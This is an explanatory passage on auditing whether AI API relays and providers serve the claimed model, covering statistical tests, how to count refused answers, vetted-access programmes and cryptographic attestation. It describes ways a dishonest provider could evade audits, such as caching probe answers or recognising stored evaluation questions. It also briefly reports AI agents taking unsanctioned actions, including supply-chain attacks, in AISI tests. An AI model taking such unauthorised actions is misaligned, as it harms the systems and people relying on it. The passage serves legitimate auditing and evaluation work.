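Zhang, Zhang and Qin also compared providers that sell the same model. They collected 1,906 answers from providers of three open models and could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The exception was a pair of high-precision copies of Llama. Some differences matched the providers' stated rounding, as when one offered a 4-bit copy of a DeepSeek model and others offered 8-bit copies. But two providers that both advertised 8-bit copies of Mistral-Nemo were almost perfectly distinguishable.

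The researchers count this as a success because the test found real differences in how providers run a model. But the same differences could cause false accusations in an ordinary audit for model substitution. If one provider in each pair were the reference and the other an honest relay, 14 of the 15 relays would look suspicious. This isn't IRIS's false-positive rate, since the comparison used a simpler test with no claimed model.

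Fang and colleagues found that IRIS wrongly flagged 4 of 16 honest endpoints when they compared each endpoint with itself, and 6 of 30 honest trials under varied settings. It also missed 12 of 60 substitutions. Zhang, Zhang and Qin measured an average false-positive rate of 1.7%, but the rate for one pair of models was 56%.

Part of the gap may come from how each team set the expected number of odd answers. Fang and colleagues' auditor assumes that 5% of an honest endpoint's answers will look odd, and fails an endpoint with nine or more odd answers out of 64. An honest endpoint whose true rate is 10% will fail about 19% of audits. Zhang, Zhang and Qin measured the rate again before each audit, using fresh answers from the claimed model. This requires more reference queries but adds no traffic to the relay. Including several honest providers in the pilot would also help, because the auditor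 could see how much they normally differ.

### Watching for changes with one token

Checking only whether an endpoint has changed is far cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token with its log-probabilities. It averages these over many requests and tests whether the averages have shifted between two periods. One request an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for hourly use of Model Equality Testing and $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. The method is also more sensitive, and could detect a single step of further training.

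Chauvin and colleagues watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody has confirmed what caused them.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Minimum output lengths can also limit checks. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there.

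*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that needs only the text. It looks for *border inputs*, prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature T, the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is e^(d/T), where d is the difference between the scores the model gives them. Suppose the tokens are exactly tied and a small update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice, but at a temperature of 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%.

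To find border inputs, the auditor sends each candidate prompt three times at the lowest temperature available and keeps the prompts that give more than one answer. The search took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. Later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only text. Chauvin and colleagues tried B3IT on 131 endpoints and found border inputs easily on most of them.

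Both methods also react to new hardware or software, so an alarm doesn't show that the model has changed. Fang and colleagues consider such methods poorly suited to relays, which change suppliers so often that an auditor can't build a stable history. The methods are more useful for official endpoints. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. An auditor could run a one-token check every hour and pay for a fuller audit only when the check raises an alarm.

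Neither method hides well. Few customers send "x" every hour, and a relay could store the genuine model's reply and return it each time.

### Batching and timing

Putting several questions in one request saves tokens because the auditor sends the instructions only once. But batching weakens a test for partial substitution, as it did with KBF. If 10% of requests go to a substitute model, the genuine model has a 12% chance of answering all 20 batches of a 200-question audit. If the auditor sends the questions one at a time, that chance is practically zero.

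A relay that keeps a customer on the same model for several requests in a row causes a similar problem. Zhang, Zhang and Qin simulated this with 80 queries and a 30% substitution rate. IRIS's power was 100% when the relay chose a model independently for each query, but 77% when it kept the same model for runs of about 16 queries.

Spreading the requests out helps in both cases. It also covers times of day when a relay may behave differently. Suppose a relay sends everything to a cheaper model between 6 p.m. and midnight to cope with heavy demand. An audit at noon would miss the switch, but 200 requests spread evenly over 24 hours would include about 50 from that period. The auditor should query the reference at the same times, in case the official model changes during the day.

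Two hundred requests in a day is about one every seven minutes, which should be well within most published rate limits. If an audit exceeds the limit, the auditor can take longer, accept less statistical power or ask the provider for a higher limit. Opening more accounts to get around a limit may break the provider's terms, and it would look like the coordinated accounts that Anthropic searches for when investigating distillation. The auditor should also check that the terms of both the relay and the reference allow this kind of testing.

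### Using requests an application already sends

A company that already uses a relay may be able to check it without sending it any extra requests. If its software sends 10,000 requests a day, the company could pick 200 at random and, if the claimed model's weights are public, score the answers with API-TAIL. If the weights are private, it could send the same 200 requests to the official endpoint and compare the answers, much as LINEUP does with conversations.

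The relay then receives only the company's normal traffic, so there are no probes to recognise. The sample also represents exactly the service the company receives, including subjects an auditor would normally leave out. The company still has to pay for the official answers, and may need permission to send its customers' data to another firm. It would also have to set the test's threshold using its own kind of prompts. If the software asks only for one-word answers, each answer may reveal too little for the test to work.

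Zhang, Zhang and Qin suggest adding a probe to real work instead, by asking the model to begin each answer with a few random digits. They didn't test this exact design, but they asked five commercial models to put 16 random bits in a line of a device log. A filter that looked for answers made only of bits caught none of these answers, and IRIS still identified the right model every time from eight answers. The application would have to remove the digits before showing the answer to a customer, and a relay that reads the prompts could still notice the odd instruction.

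## How should blocked, refused or missing answers be counted?

An audit of 300 questions rarely produces 300 usable answers. A filter may block some questions, a busy server may time out, and the auditor's software may find no readable answer in some replies. How the auditor counts these gaps can determine whether the endpoint passes. The gaps are rarely random, so the auditor usually can't ignore them and treat the remaining answers as a fair sample.

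### Where the gaps fall

A safety classifier reacts to content, so it tends to block the same questions each time. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) sent 17 models reworded versions of 222 questions about language and literature. Claude Fable 5 left 47 of 2,131 prompts unanswered, and the logs show that a content filter blocked all 47. The model didn't answer any version of three of the questions. In an earlier run with the original wording, it left six questions blank after three attempts at each. One of these asked for an analysis of the nonsense sentence "precutatording aferts can be retrous".

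Models also differ in what they decline. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) asked 25 models which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query. One Claude Sonnet model declined about 25% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 about 5%, while the other 23 models never declined. Refusals can also depend on language, as in *HealMed* (2026), where GPT-4o refused no medical questions in English but 2% in Zulu. A relay that refuses much more or less often than the reference may therefore be running a different model.

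An overloaded server drops answers at particular times, whatever the question, and this can still bias an audit. If a relay switches to a cheaper model in the busy evening hours, the missing answers come from those hours, so the audit can undercount the cheaper model's answers.

A program can miscount a reply because of its format. One relay that Wu and colleagues tested sent its answers as a stream of fragments, although they had asked for a single reply. Their software could read the stream, but a simpler program might have recorded every answer as missing. A program can also mistake a refusal for an answer. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, searched for refusals using phrases such as "I can't". Their first search missed 20 refusals because the model's replies contained a curly apostrophe.

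A dishonest provider could return errors for questions that its substitute model would get wrong. The missing answers would then be concentrated among the most revealing questions, which the official endpoint would answer normally. There seems to be no documented case of a relay doing this on purpose, but a cheap substitute that replies "I don't know" to obscure questions would produce much the same pattern by accident.

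### What each scoring rule does

| Rule | Honest endpoint | Dishonest endpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop the gaps | A filter or fault does it little harm | Can pass by leaving revealing questions unanswered |
| Count gaps as mismatches | A filter or fault can make it fail | Gains nothing by withholding answers |
| Retry | Recovers from overload, but rarely from a filter | Gets another chance to use the genuine model |
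| Test the missing rate separately | May fail this test, but the result doesn't accuse it of substitution | Can't withhold many answers unnoticed |

In the current version of KBF, the method based on obscure facts, Fang and colleagues retry batches with many parsing failures, then leave any answers that are still missing or unreadable out of both the mismatch count and the total. They do the same with the reference's answers. This protects honest relays, which is their main concern, and makes little difference when few answers are missing. In one retest of a Gemini model, they dropped one answer out of 210.

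The rule is risky when gaps are common. KBF also drops numbers outside a preset range, which for boiling points runs from −300 to 600 °C. A substitute's wrong answer of 500 °C therefore counts as a mismatch, while a wrong answer of 5,000 °C is ignored. Taken literally, the published procedure would return "SAME" for an endpoint that answered nothing, because zero mismatches can't exceed the limit.

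*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, does the opposite and counts every refusal, error and missing answer as wrong. Every model is therefore scored on the same number of questions, and none can raise its score by skipping hard ones. This makes sense for an exam, but in an identity check it can make the genuine model fail. Suppose an auditor sends 300 questions and has calibrated an upper bound of 6% on the genuine model's mismatch rate. Under the binomial test that KBF uses, an endpoint fails with 26 or more mismatches. If the genuine model mismatches on 4% of its answers and a filter blocks 15 questions, an endpoint serving that model will fail about 59% of audits when the blocked questions count as mismatches. It will almost never fail if the auditor drops them.

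Wu and colleagues left failed calls out of the accuracy comparison and counted safety refusals as wrong answers, then repeated the analysis without the refusals. In the second round, one relay selling Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official endpoint refused one. The relay failed when refusals counted as wrong but passed when they were left out. Both results are useful to a customer because they show that the relay refused far more often than the official service, but that the answers it did give were about as accurate.

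The counting rule can also reverse a ranking. In the LALA study, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, a small model from Mistral, gave no readable answer to 35.5% of the prompts. With those failures counted as zero, it scored 19.3%, while a related model scored 27.9%. With the failures excluded, and only the questions it answered at least once included, it scored 29.8% and the related model 28.3%.

Retrying works best for timeouts and overload. An endpoint that fails on a random 20% of requests will leave only 0.8% of questions unanswered after three attempts, so the auditor should also report the first-attempt failure rate. Retrying a refusal is less useful and can do harm, since the sender may lose access after repeated flagged requests. Wu and colleagues did not let a retry replace a completed answer or a refusal. Without this rule, an auditor could keep asking until the endpoint gave the expected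 answer.

### An example with 60 missing answers

In this made-up audit, an endpoint answers 240 of 300 questions and leaves 60 unanswered. Of the 240 answers, 20 are mismatches. The upper bound on the genuine model's mismatch rate is again 6%.

| How the auditor treats the 60 gaps | Mismatches | p-value | Result at a 5% significance level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drops them | 20 of 240 (8.3%) | 8.7% | Pass |
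| Assumes they would all have matched | 20 of 300 (6.7%) | 35% | Pass |
| Assumes they would all have mismatched | 80 of 300 (26.7%) | Practically zero | Fail |

The endpoint passed, but it would have failed if only six of the 60 missing answers had been mismatches, which would have brought the total number of mismatches to 26.

The auditor can test the missing rate separately. If the reference leaves 2% of questions unanswered, an endpoint that behaves the same way should leave about six of 300 unanswered. If questions fail independently, the chance of 60 or more missing answers is practically zero. But if the auditor sent ten questions per request, the 60 missing answers might come from just six failed requests out of 30. With a 2% failure rate per request, six or more failures would occur in about one audit in 40,000. That is still strong evidence of a difference, unless one short outage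 caused all six failures, which would make them a single event.

A failed missing-rate test shows that the endpoint has more missing answers than the reference, which could be due to a filter, a fault or a different model. Running two tests also gives an honest endpoint two chances to fail. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, an auditor could use a significance level of 2.5% for each test.

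### Worst-case bounds

The last two rows of the table are an example of *worst-case bounds*. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the method, which Manski proposed in 1989 for data with missing outcomes. It makes no assumption about why the data are missing. If a share m of the answers is missing and the mismatch rate among the rest is a, the mismatch rate for the full set must lie between

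(1 − m) · a and (1 − m) · a + m

The lower bound assumes that every missing answer would have matched, and the upper bound assumes that none would have. In the example, m is 20% and a is 8.3%, so the range is 6.7% to 26.7%. The range is always as wide as the share of missing answers, m.

Critics usually object that such ranges are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician Cochran used the idea for surveys in 1953 but abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. The criticism is fair if an auditor stops at the range of 6.7% to 26.7%, but the width also shows how many more answers the auditor needs. Suppose that overload caused the gaps, and a retry the next morning recovers 57 of the 60 missing answers, two of them mismatches. There are now 22 mismatches and three gaps. Even if all three gaps were mismatches, the total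 would be 25 and the endpoint would still pass.

When both the relay and the reference have missing answers, the auditor can borrow a method from medicine. *Thresholds for statistical and clinical significance in systematic reviews with meta-analytic methods* recommends two extreme calculations for trials in which patients drop out. One assumes good outcomes for everyone missing from the treatment group and bad outcomes for everyone missing from the control group, and the other assumes the reverse. For an audit, the first calculation would count the relay's missing answers as correct and the reference's as wrong. If both calculations give the same verdict, the missing answers don't affect it.

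In their second round, Wu and colleagues scored only 76 of a planned 125 answers from one relay selling Claude Opus 5, and found no evidence that it differed from the official model. But with 49 answers missing, the worst-case range for the relay's accuracy is 39 percentage points wide. Over the two rounds, the relay disabled three of the researchers' access keys after safety refusals, which may explain some of the missing answers.

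### Three possible verdicts

KBF returns only "SAME" or "DIFFERENT", so an audit with too few answers to show a difference ends as "SAME". Worst-case bounds allow three verdicts. An endpoint is *inconsistent* with the reference if it fails even when every blocked, refused or missing answer counts as a match. It is *consistent* if it passes even when all of these count as mismatches. Otherwise, it *could not be tested*.

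With 300 questions and a bound of 6%, an endpoint is inconsistent if it has 26 or more actual mismatches, however many answers are missing. It is consistent if its mismatches and missing answers total 25 or fewer. The endpoint with 20 mismatches and 60 missing answers could not be tested, although it would have passed if we had dropped the missing answers.

This standard is strict. An honest endpoint with 12 mismatches passes only if it has at most 13 gaps, or 4.3% of the questions. The auditor can relax the standard by sending the missing questions to the official endpoint at about the same time. If the official endpoint blocks some of them too, the auditor can remove those questions from both sides and recalculate the pass mark for the smaller set, so that a filter that applies to all users doesn't count against the relay. Gaps that appear only at the relay should stay in the calculation,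 even though different trust signals on the two accounts could cause them.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also withheld their main measure when they had fewer than 100 usable items. Their API credit ran out during one task, leaving two Claude models with 17 and 80 items, so they published no result for those two.

A dishonest relay could still avoid being judged "inconsistent" by refusing to answer, but it would not be judged "consistent" either. If the verdict is repeatedly "could not be tested" while the official endpoint answers the same questions, a customer has good reason to buy elsewhere, even without proof of substitution.

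### What to record

An auditor can sort the gaps by cause only with a detailed log. For every attempt, including the failed ones, it should contain:

- the exact request, its settings and the time of sending
- the status code, the stop reason and the unedited reply
- the model name returned and any fallback notice
- which attempt it was, and why the auditor retried
- the reference's record for the same question, sent at about the same time

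Error codes alone aren't enough to identify refusals, because Anthropic returns a refusal with the status code for success. The stop reason also varies by company. Bellibatlu and colleagues list "refusal" for Anthropic, "content_filter" for services that follow OpenAI's format, and "SAFETY" or "RECITATION" for Google. A program that checks for only one company's stop reasons would report no refusals for the others. Relays can also change the stop reason when they translate between formats. Wu and colleagues found one that returned a Claude refusal as "content_filter".

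The model name is worth saving, but it is weak evidence because the relay controls it. One relay returned a dated version name for GPT-6 Astra in 101 of 185 replies and an undated name in the rest. The relay may have been using two routes to the model, or it may just have been labelling the replies inconsistently.

Same-day reference records matter because the official results vary too. In Wu and colleagues' collections, the official GPT-6 Astra's accuracy ranged from 95.2% to 99.2%. Saving the unedited replies lets the auditor correct a parsing mistake later without resending the requests. It also helps with replies that are neither full answers nor refusals, such as when the model answers nine questions in a batch and declines the tenth.

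The published result should give the number of questions sent as well as the mismatch rate. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusals as a separate result, broken down by the groups under comparison. In their study of bias, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Dropping the refusals hid this difference, and even with the refusals included, six of the seven scoring tools didn't detect it. The seventh appeared to detect it, but only because its list of offensive words included "can", which it found in "I can't". An audit can similarly report the number of refusals, errors and unreadable replies for each subject, next to the same counts for the reference.

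## Which checks need the provider's cooperation?

An auditor who avoids sensitive subjects will see fewer refusals, but harmless questions can't measure a model's dangerous capabilities, its resistance to misuse, or the provider's filters. For example, they can't show whether the model could help someone attack a power company, or whether the filters would stop it. To measure these things, testers have to send the kinds of request that providers try to block. They should do so openly and with permission, because a provider can't tell a secret test of this kind from an attack.

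In September 2026, for example, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people rely on, and harmless factual questions, such as ones about boiling points, would not have revealed the difference between the models.

Such tests can go wrong even when experts run them. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in a set of 122 cybersecurity test runs in July 2026. Some agents reached real systems, but AISI found no real-world harm and later tightened the security of its evaluations. A tester working in secret would find it much harder to contain or explain an accident like that.

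Testing the filters also works better with the provider's help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of its classifiers. Government testers found weaknesses before and after release. A member of the public can access only the current version and may not be able to tell whether the classifier or the model itself refused a request.

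### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies relax their cybersecurity safeguards for customers they have checked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of legitimate work. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak. The table combines Daybreak's rules, as of November, with those in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

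| Tier | Who can apply | What the tier allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure |
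| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra too, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |

Individuals have to prove their identity to join either programme, and OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team decisions were taking longer because of high demand. It works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

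Organisations that join OpenAI's programme accept a contract included in the application form. If a customer breaks the programme's rules and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI as a result, the customer has to pay. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

These programmes are for people who use a model for security work, which isn't quite the same as testing the model. An evaluator could probably use them to measure how well a model finds flaws in the evaluator's own deliberately vulnerable software. But Anthropic's programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it wouldn't help with questions about biology. It covers the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable. Neither company lets an approved customer resell this access to people who can prompt the model directly, so an auditor can't expect to get it through a relay.

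OpenAI warns that its systems may still block, slow or reroute approved users' requests, and that the model itself may decline them. These users can also get the public safeguards by mistake, because OpenAI leaves the relaxed ones off until someone enables them. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a direct request that doesn't specify a tier gets standard safeguards, whereas earlier models default to the highest tier available to the customer. An ordinary-looking reply doesn't confirm that the relaxed safeguards are on, so a tester who overlooks this setting could publish results for the wrong configuration.

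The companies also have different rules on data retention. Anthropic requires everyone in its programme to accept data retention so that it can look for misuse, except organisations already exempt for Fable or Mythos. OpenAI keeps each customer's existing settings, but customers with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), this system checks for misuse across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

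### Government institutes and hired auditors

Government institutes can get broader access, including to unreleased models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the subjects AISI covered in its first two years of testing, among them cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, autonomous behaviour and safeguards.

This testing is voluntary in Britain and the United States. Britain's AI minister has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finalised its framework in August. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published it in September, so outsiders could not see what the tests involved.

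Politics can also affect access. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Companies can also hire testers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the work. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) classes contracted research as second-party evaluation and reserves "third-party" for researchers who have no contract with the provider. The distinction is useful because a company that picks and pays its auditor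 may influence what the auditor tests.

Deeper access carries its own risks. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, developed a matrix of the risks of each type of access to closed models and ways to reduce them.

### Terms of service and legal protection

Researchers without such an agreement depend on the provider's terms of service. Stanford CRFM warns that terms against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter people from looking for flaws.

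A broad reading of those terms could cover even a harmless check. Each factual question in a KBF audit is ordinary use, but the audit as a whole collects data automatically and tries to uncover something the provider may be hiding. The provider would probably close the auditor's account rather than sue, but the auditor can't be certain of that.

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists, more than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in an open letter in March 2024. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* summarises a review which found that none of seven top developers offered comprehensive protection for outside researchers. It adds that companies often suspend researchers who report flaws.

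In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action against it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. Adoption is voluntary, so researchers need to check whether the company they want to test has signed up.

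CyberScoop compares the framework with the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue a researcher or close their account.

It isn't clear that either would protect someone checking which model a relay serves. Both focus on flaws in a system, and selling GLM as Claude doesn't expose a flaw in either model. Legal protection also doesn't turn off a classifier, so a protected researcher could still get refusals or answers from a fallback model.

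### Which configuration did the tester see?

A test declared to the provider can cover sensitive subjects, but the tester may get a different service than the public does. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak Blue users would get GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cybersecurity guardrails. An undeclared check made of harmless questions uses the public service but can't cover sensitive subjects.

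Filters can change a result substantially. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 authorised hacking exercises with the filters off, and it solves 60. In the public service, a filter sends 80 of the exercises to an older model, which solves 20% of them. The main model solves 60% of the remaining 20, so the public service would solve 16 + 12 = 28 exercises.

Both figures are useful. Someone who worries that criminals will get past the filter or steal the model needs to know about the 60. The 28 shows what an ordinary customer gets if the filter works as intended. An evaluator who publishes only one should state which configuration produced it.

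The provider knows who is running a declared test, so it could give the tester a better model or more computing power even if none of the questions were recognisable. To do this during an undeclared check, it would first have to spot the auditor. Another weakness of pre-release tests is that the developer may change the model before the public gets it.

### Linking a declared evaluation to the public service

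An evaluator can combine the two kinds of test. Suppose a government institute tests Claude Fable 5.2 with its cybersecurity filters off. During the same sessions, it asks 200 obscure but harmless questions about astronomy and programming languages and records the answers. After the release, an auditor sends the same 200 questions to the public endpoint from an ordinary account. If the answers match within KBF's margin, the endpoint probably runs the model the institute tested, at least for questions of that kind.

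The institute should record the harmless answers during the evaluation. If it collected them later from the official public service, the comparison would show only that two public endpoints agree.

A match on the astronomy questions still doesn't show that the public gets the evaluated model on sensitive questions. On Anthropic's own service, Opus 4.8 rather than Fable answers flagged requests about hacking, so the institute's findings about Fable would not describe those answers.

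A match also doesn't show that the filters or the system prompt are the same. KBF's tolerance of differences in deployment is a drawback here, because an evaluator checking whether the public service is safe cares about those differences.

A lightly altered model might also pass. KBF did not flag any of the nine providers that served quantised copies. A few hundred further training examples could weaken a model's refusals without changing its answers about distant asteroids. The rank test by Zhu and colleagues can detect some such changes, but it needs the model's weights.

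If the developer itself is under suspicion, it could also cheat on the 200 questions. It received them during the evaluation and may have stored them, so it could recognise them when they arrive again and answer with the evaluated model. The auditor can't just write new questions, because only the evaluated model can supply the reference answers. This risk is much smaller when the suspect is a relay that has never seen the questions.

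An evaluator can measure part of the gap between the two configurations directly. OpenAI lets approved customers choose standard or reduced safeguards for each request, so an evaluator could run the same authorised exercises both ways and compare the scores. Anthropic's customers can do something similar with two workspaces, only one of which has the relaxed safeguards. The evaluator should agree this with the provider first, because the exercises sent under standard safeguards may set off alarms. Even under standard safeguards, the provider may filter a vetted organisation's requests less strictly than a stranger's because it trusts the organisation more.

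### What returned log-probabilities add

An auditor can learn more from each answer if the endpoint also returns log-probabilities. Suppose an endpoint returns "Thanks so much" with log-probabilities of −0.11, −2.30 and −0.05 for the three words, each a single token. The auditor's own copy of the claimed model gives −0.12, −2.27 and −0.05 for the same text, while a suspected substitute gives −0.36, −0.92 and −0.06. Either model could have written this reply, but the second log-probability fits only the claimed model.

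An auditor doesn't need special questions to check whether an endpoint runs a descendant of a known model, such as a version with further training. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?* (ICML 2026), Kim and Lee tested this without any control over the prompts. Across 182 variants from six model families, a measure based on one log-probability per token achieved AUROCs of 0.85 to 1.00. The comparison was hard because the models that were not descendants came from the same family.

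A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 43% of descendants at the low end of that range (an AUROC of 0.85) and about 95% at the high end (0.99). These figures assume that the scores for descendants and other models follow bell curves of equal width.

The method can't identify which descendant is running. A version of the model with its refusals trained away is still a descendant, so a positive result would not show that the public gets the version an institute evaluated. The method also fails under adversarial system prompts, which is a serious limitation because a dishonest provider can add one with almost no effort. A hidden prompt changes the probability of each token, and the auditor can't reproduce that change without seeing the prompt. Kim and Lee therefore recommend the method for "triage". It can help an auditor decide which endpoints to investigate, but it can't prove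 an accusation.

The signal disappeared without log-probabilities, although methods that compare texts could still work if the auditor knew the prompts. Kim and Lee therefore propose that providers return at least one log-probability per token, the smallest disclosure they tested that made this kind of screening possible.

Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues compared in March 2025, seven returned at least that much, and the other four (Anthropic, AWS Bedrock, Mistral and Nebius) returned none. Providers have some reason to be careful with this information. After researchers showed that a setting for adjusting token scores could reveal a model's full set of scores, several major providers removed or restricted the setting.

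A dishonest relay could also fake the log-probabilities. If it had the genuine model's weights, it could generate the answer with a cheap model and use the genuine one only to score it. The log-probabilities would then match those from the auditor's copy, but the text might contain more unlikely words than the genuine model usually produces. API-TAIL checks for this.

### Signed responses, trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

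Other kinds of evidence come with the response and don't depend on the wording of the question. A customer can check them on everyday requests, so a provider gains nothing by recognising an auditor.

| Evidence | What it shows | Cost | Who must adopt it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities | The answer fits a known model or its relatives | Very little | The provider |
| Signed response | The developer vouches for the answer and the model's name | Very little | The developer, and any relay has to pass the signature on |
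| Trusted hardware | A chip ran particular software and weights | Suitable chips and some speed | Whoever runs the model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Particular weights produced the answer | Very heavy computation | Whoever runs the model |

A *signed response* carries a code that only the developer can create but anyone can check. Suppose Anthropic signed each response together with the request, the time, the model requested and the model that answered. If a relay passed off an answer from GLM as Claude's, the answer would have no valid signature. If the relay asked Anthropic for a cheaper model, the signed record would show that model. In the earlier example of an honest relay that failed an audit because of fallback, the record would show that the relay had asked for Fable and that Anthropic had answered with Opus 4.8.

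The signature would not prove that the developer ran the model it named, so it helps against relays but not against a dishonest developer. If a relay adds its own system prompt, customers can't check a signature that covers the whole request unless the relay shows them the prompt. An unauthorised relay would also want to remove any signature that let the developer trace its account, and customers who can't buy elsewhere might accept responses without one.

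*Trusted hardware* can provide evidence about the developer as well. A protected part of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, calculates a short code, or *hash*, from the software and weights it has loaded. It signs the hash with a key from the chip's manufacturer. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash. The customer's software checks the signature and sends its requests through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment, so another computer can't answer instead.

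Trusted hardware works only if the provider has suitable chips and chooses to use them. The customer also has to trust the manufacturer and know which hash belongs to the claimed model. Cai and colleagues consider trusted hardware promising because it reduces performance less than a cryptographic proof does.

To use a *zero-knowledge proof*, the provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it then supplies a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced that answer. This method doesn't require trust in a chip, but Cai and colleagues describe the extra computation as substantial for large language models.

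*Trust from afar* combines its statistical test with a proof that each answer came from the model the provider committed to, because a provider could pass the test alone by switching models during the audit. The proof is not enough by itself either, since a provider could commit to a cheap model and give valid proofs for every answer. The statistical test checks whether the committed model behaves like the trusted reference. If it does, proofs attached to later answers show that the provider has not switched models since.

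Proofs work only if customers can demand them for ordinary requests. A provider that issued them only to auditors could still give everyone else a cheaper model. To save computation, the provider could prove only a sample of answers that the customer picks at random, as long as it has to commit to how it produced every answer before learning which ones it must prove. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests, a random sample of 30 answers has a 96% chance of including at least one that it can't prove.

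With trusted hardware or zero-knowledge proofs, an institute could record the code for the weights it evaluated, and customers could look for the same code in their own responses. This would tie the public service much more closely to the declared evaluation, because even a lightly retrained copy would have a different code. But weights that an honest provider had rounded for speed would also have a different code, so someone would have to decide which versions count as the same model. The code for the weights also does not cover filters. Trusted hardware could cover them if they ran inside the protected environment, but the provider would then have to publish a new code every time it adjusted a classifier.
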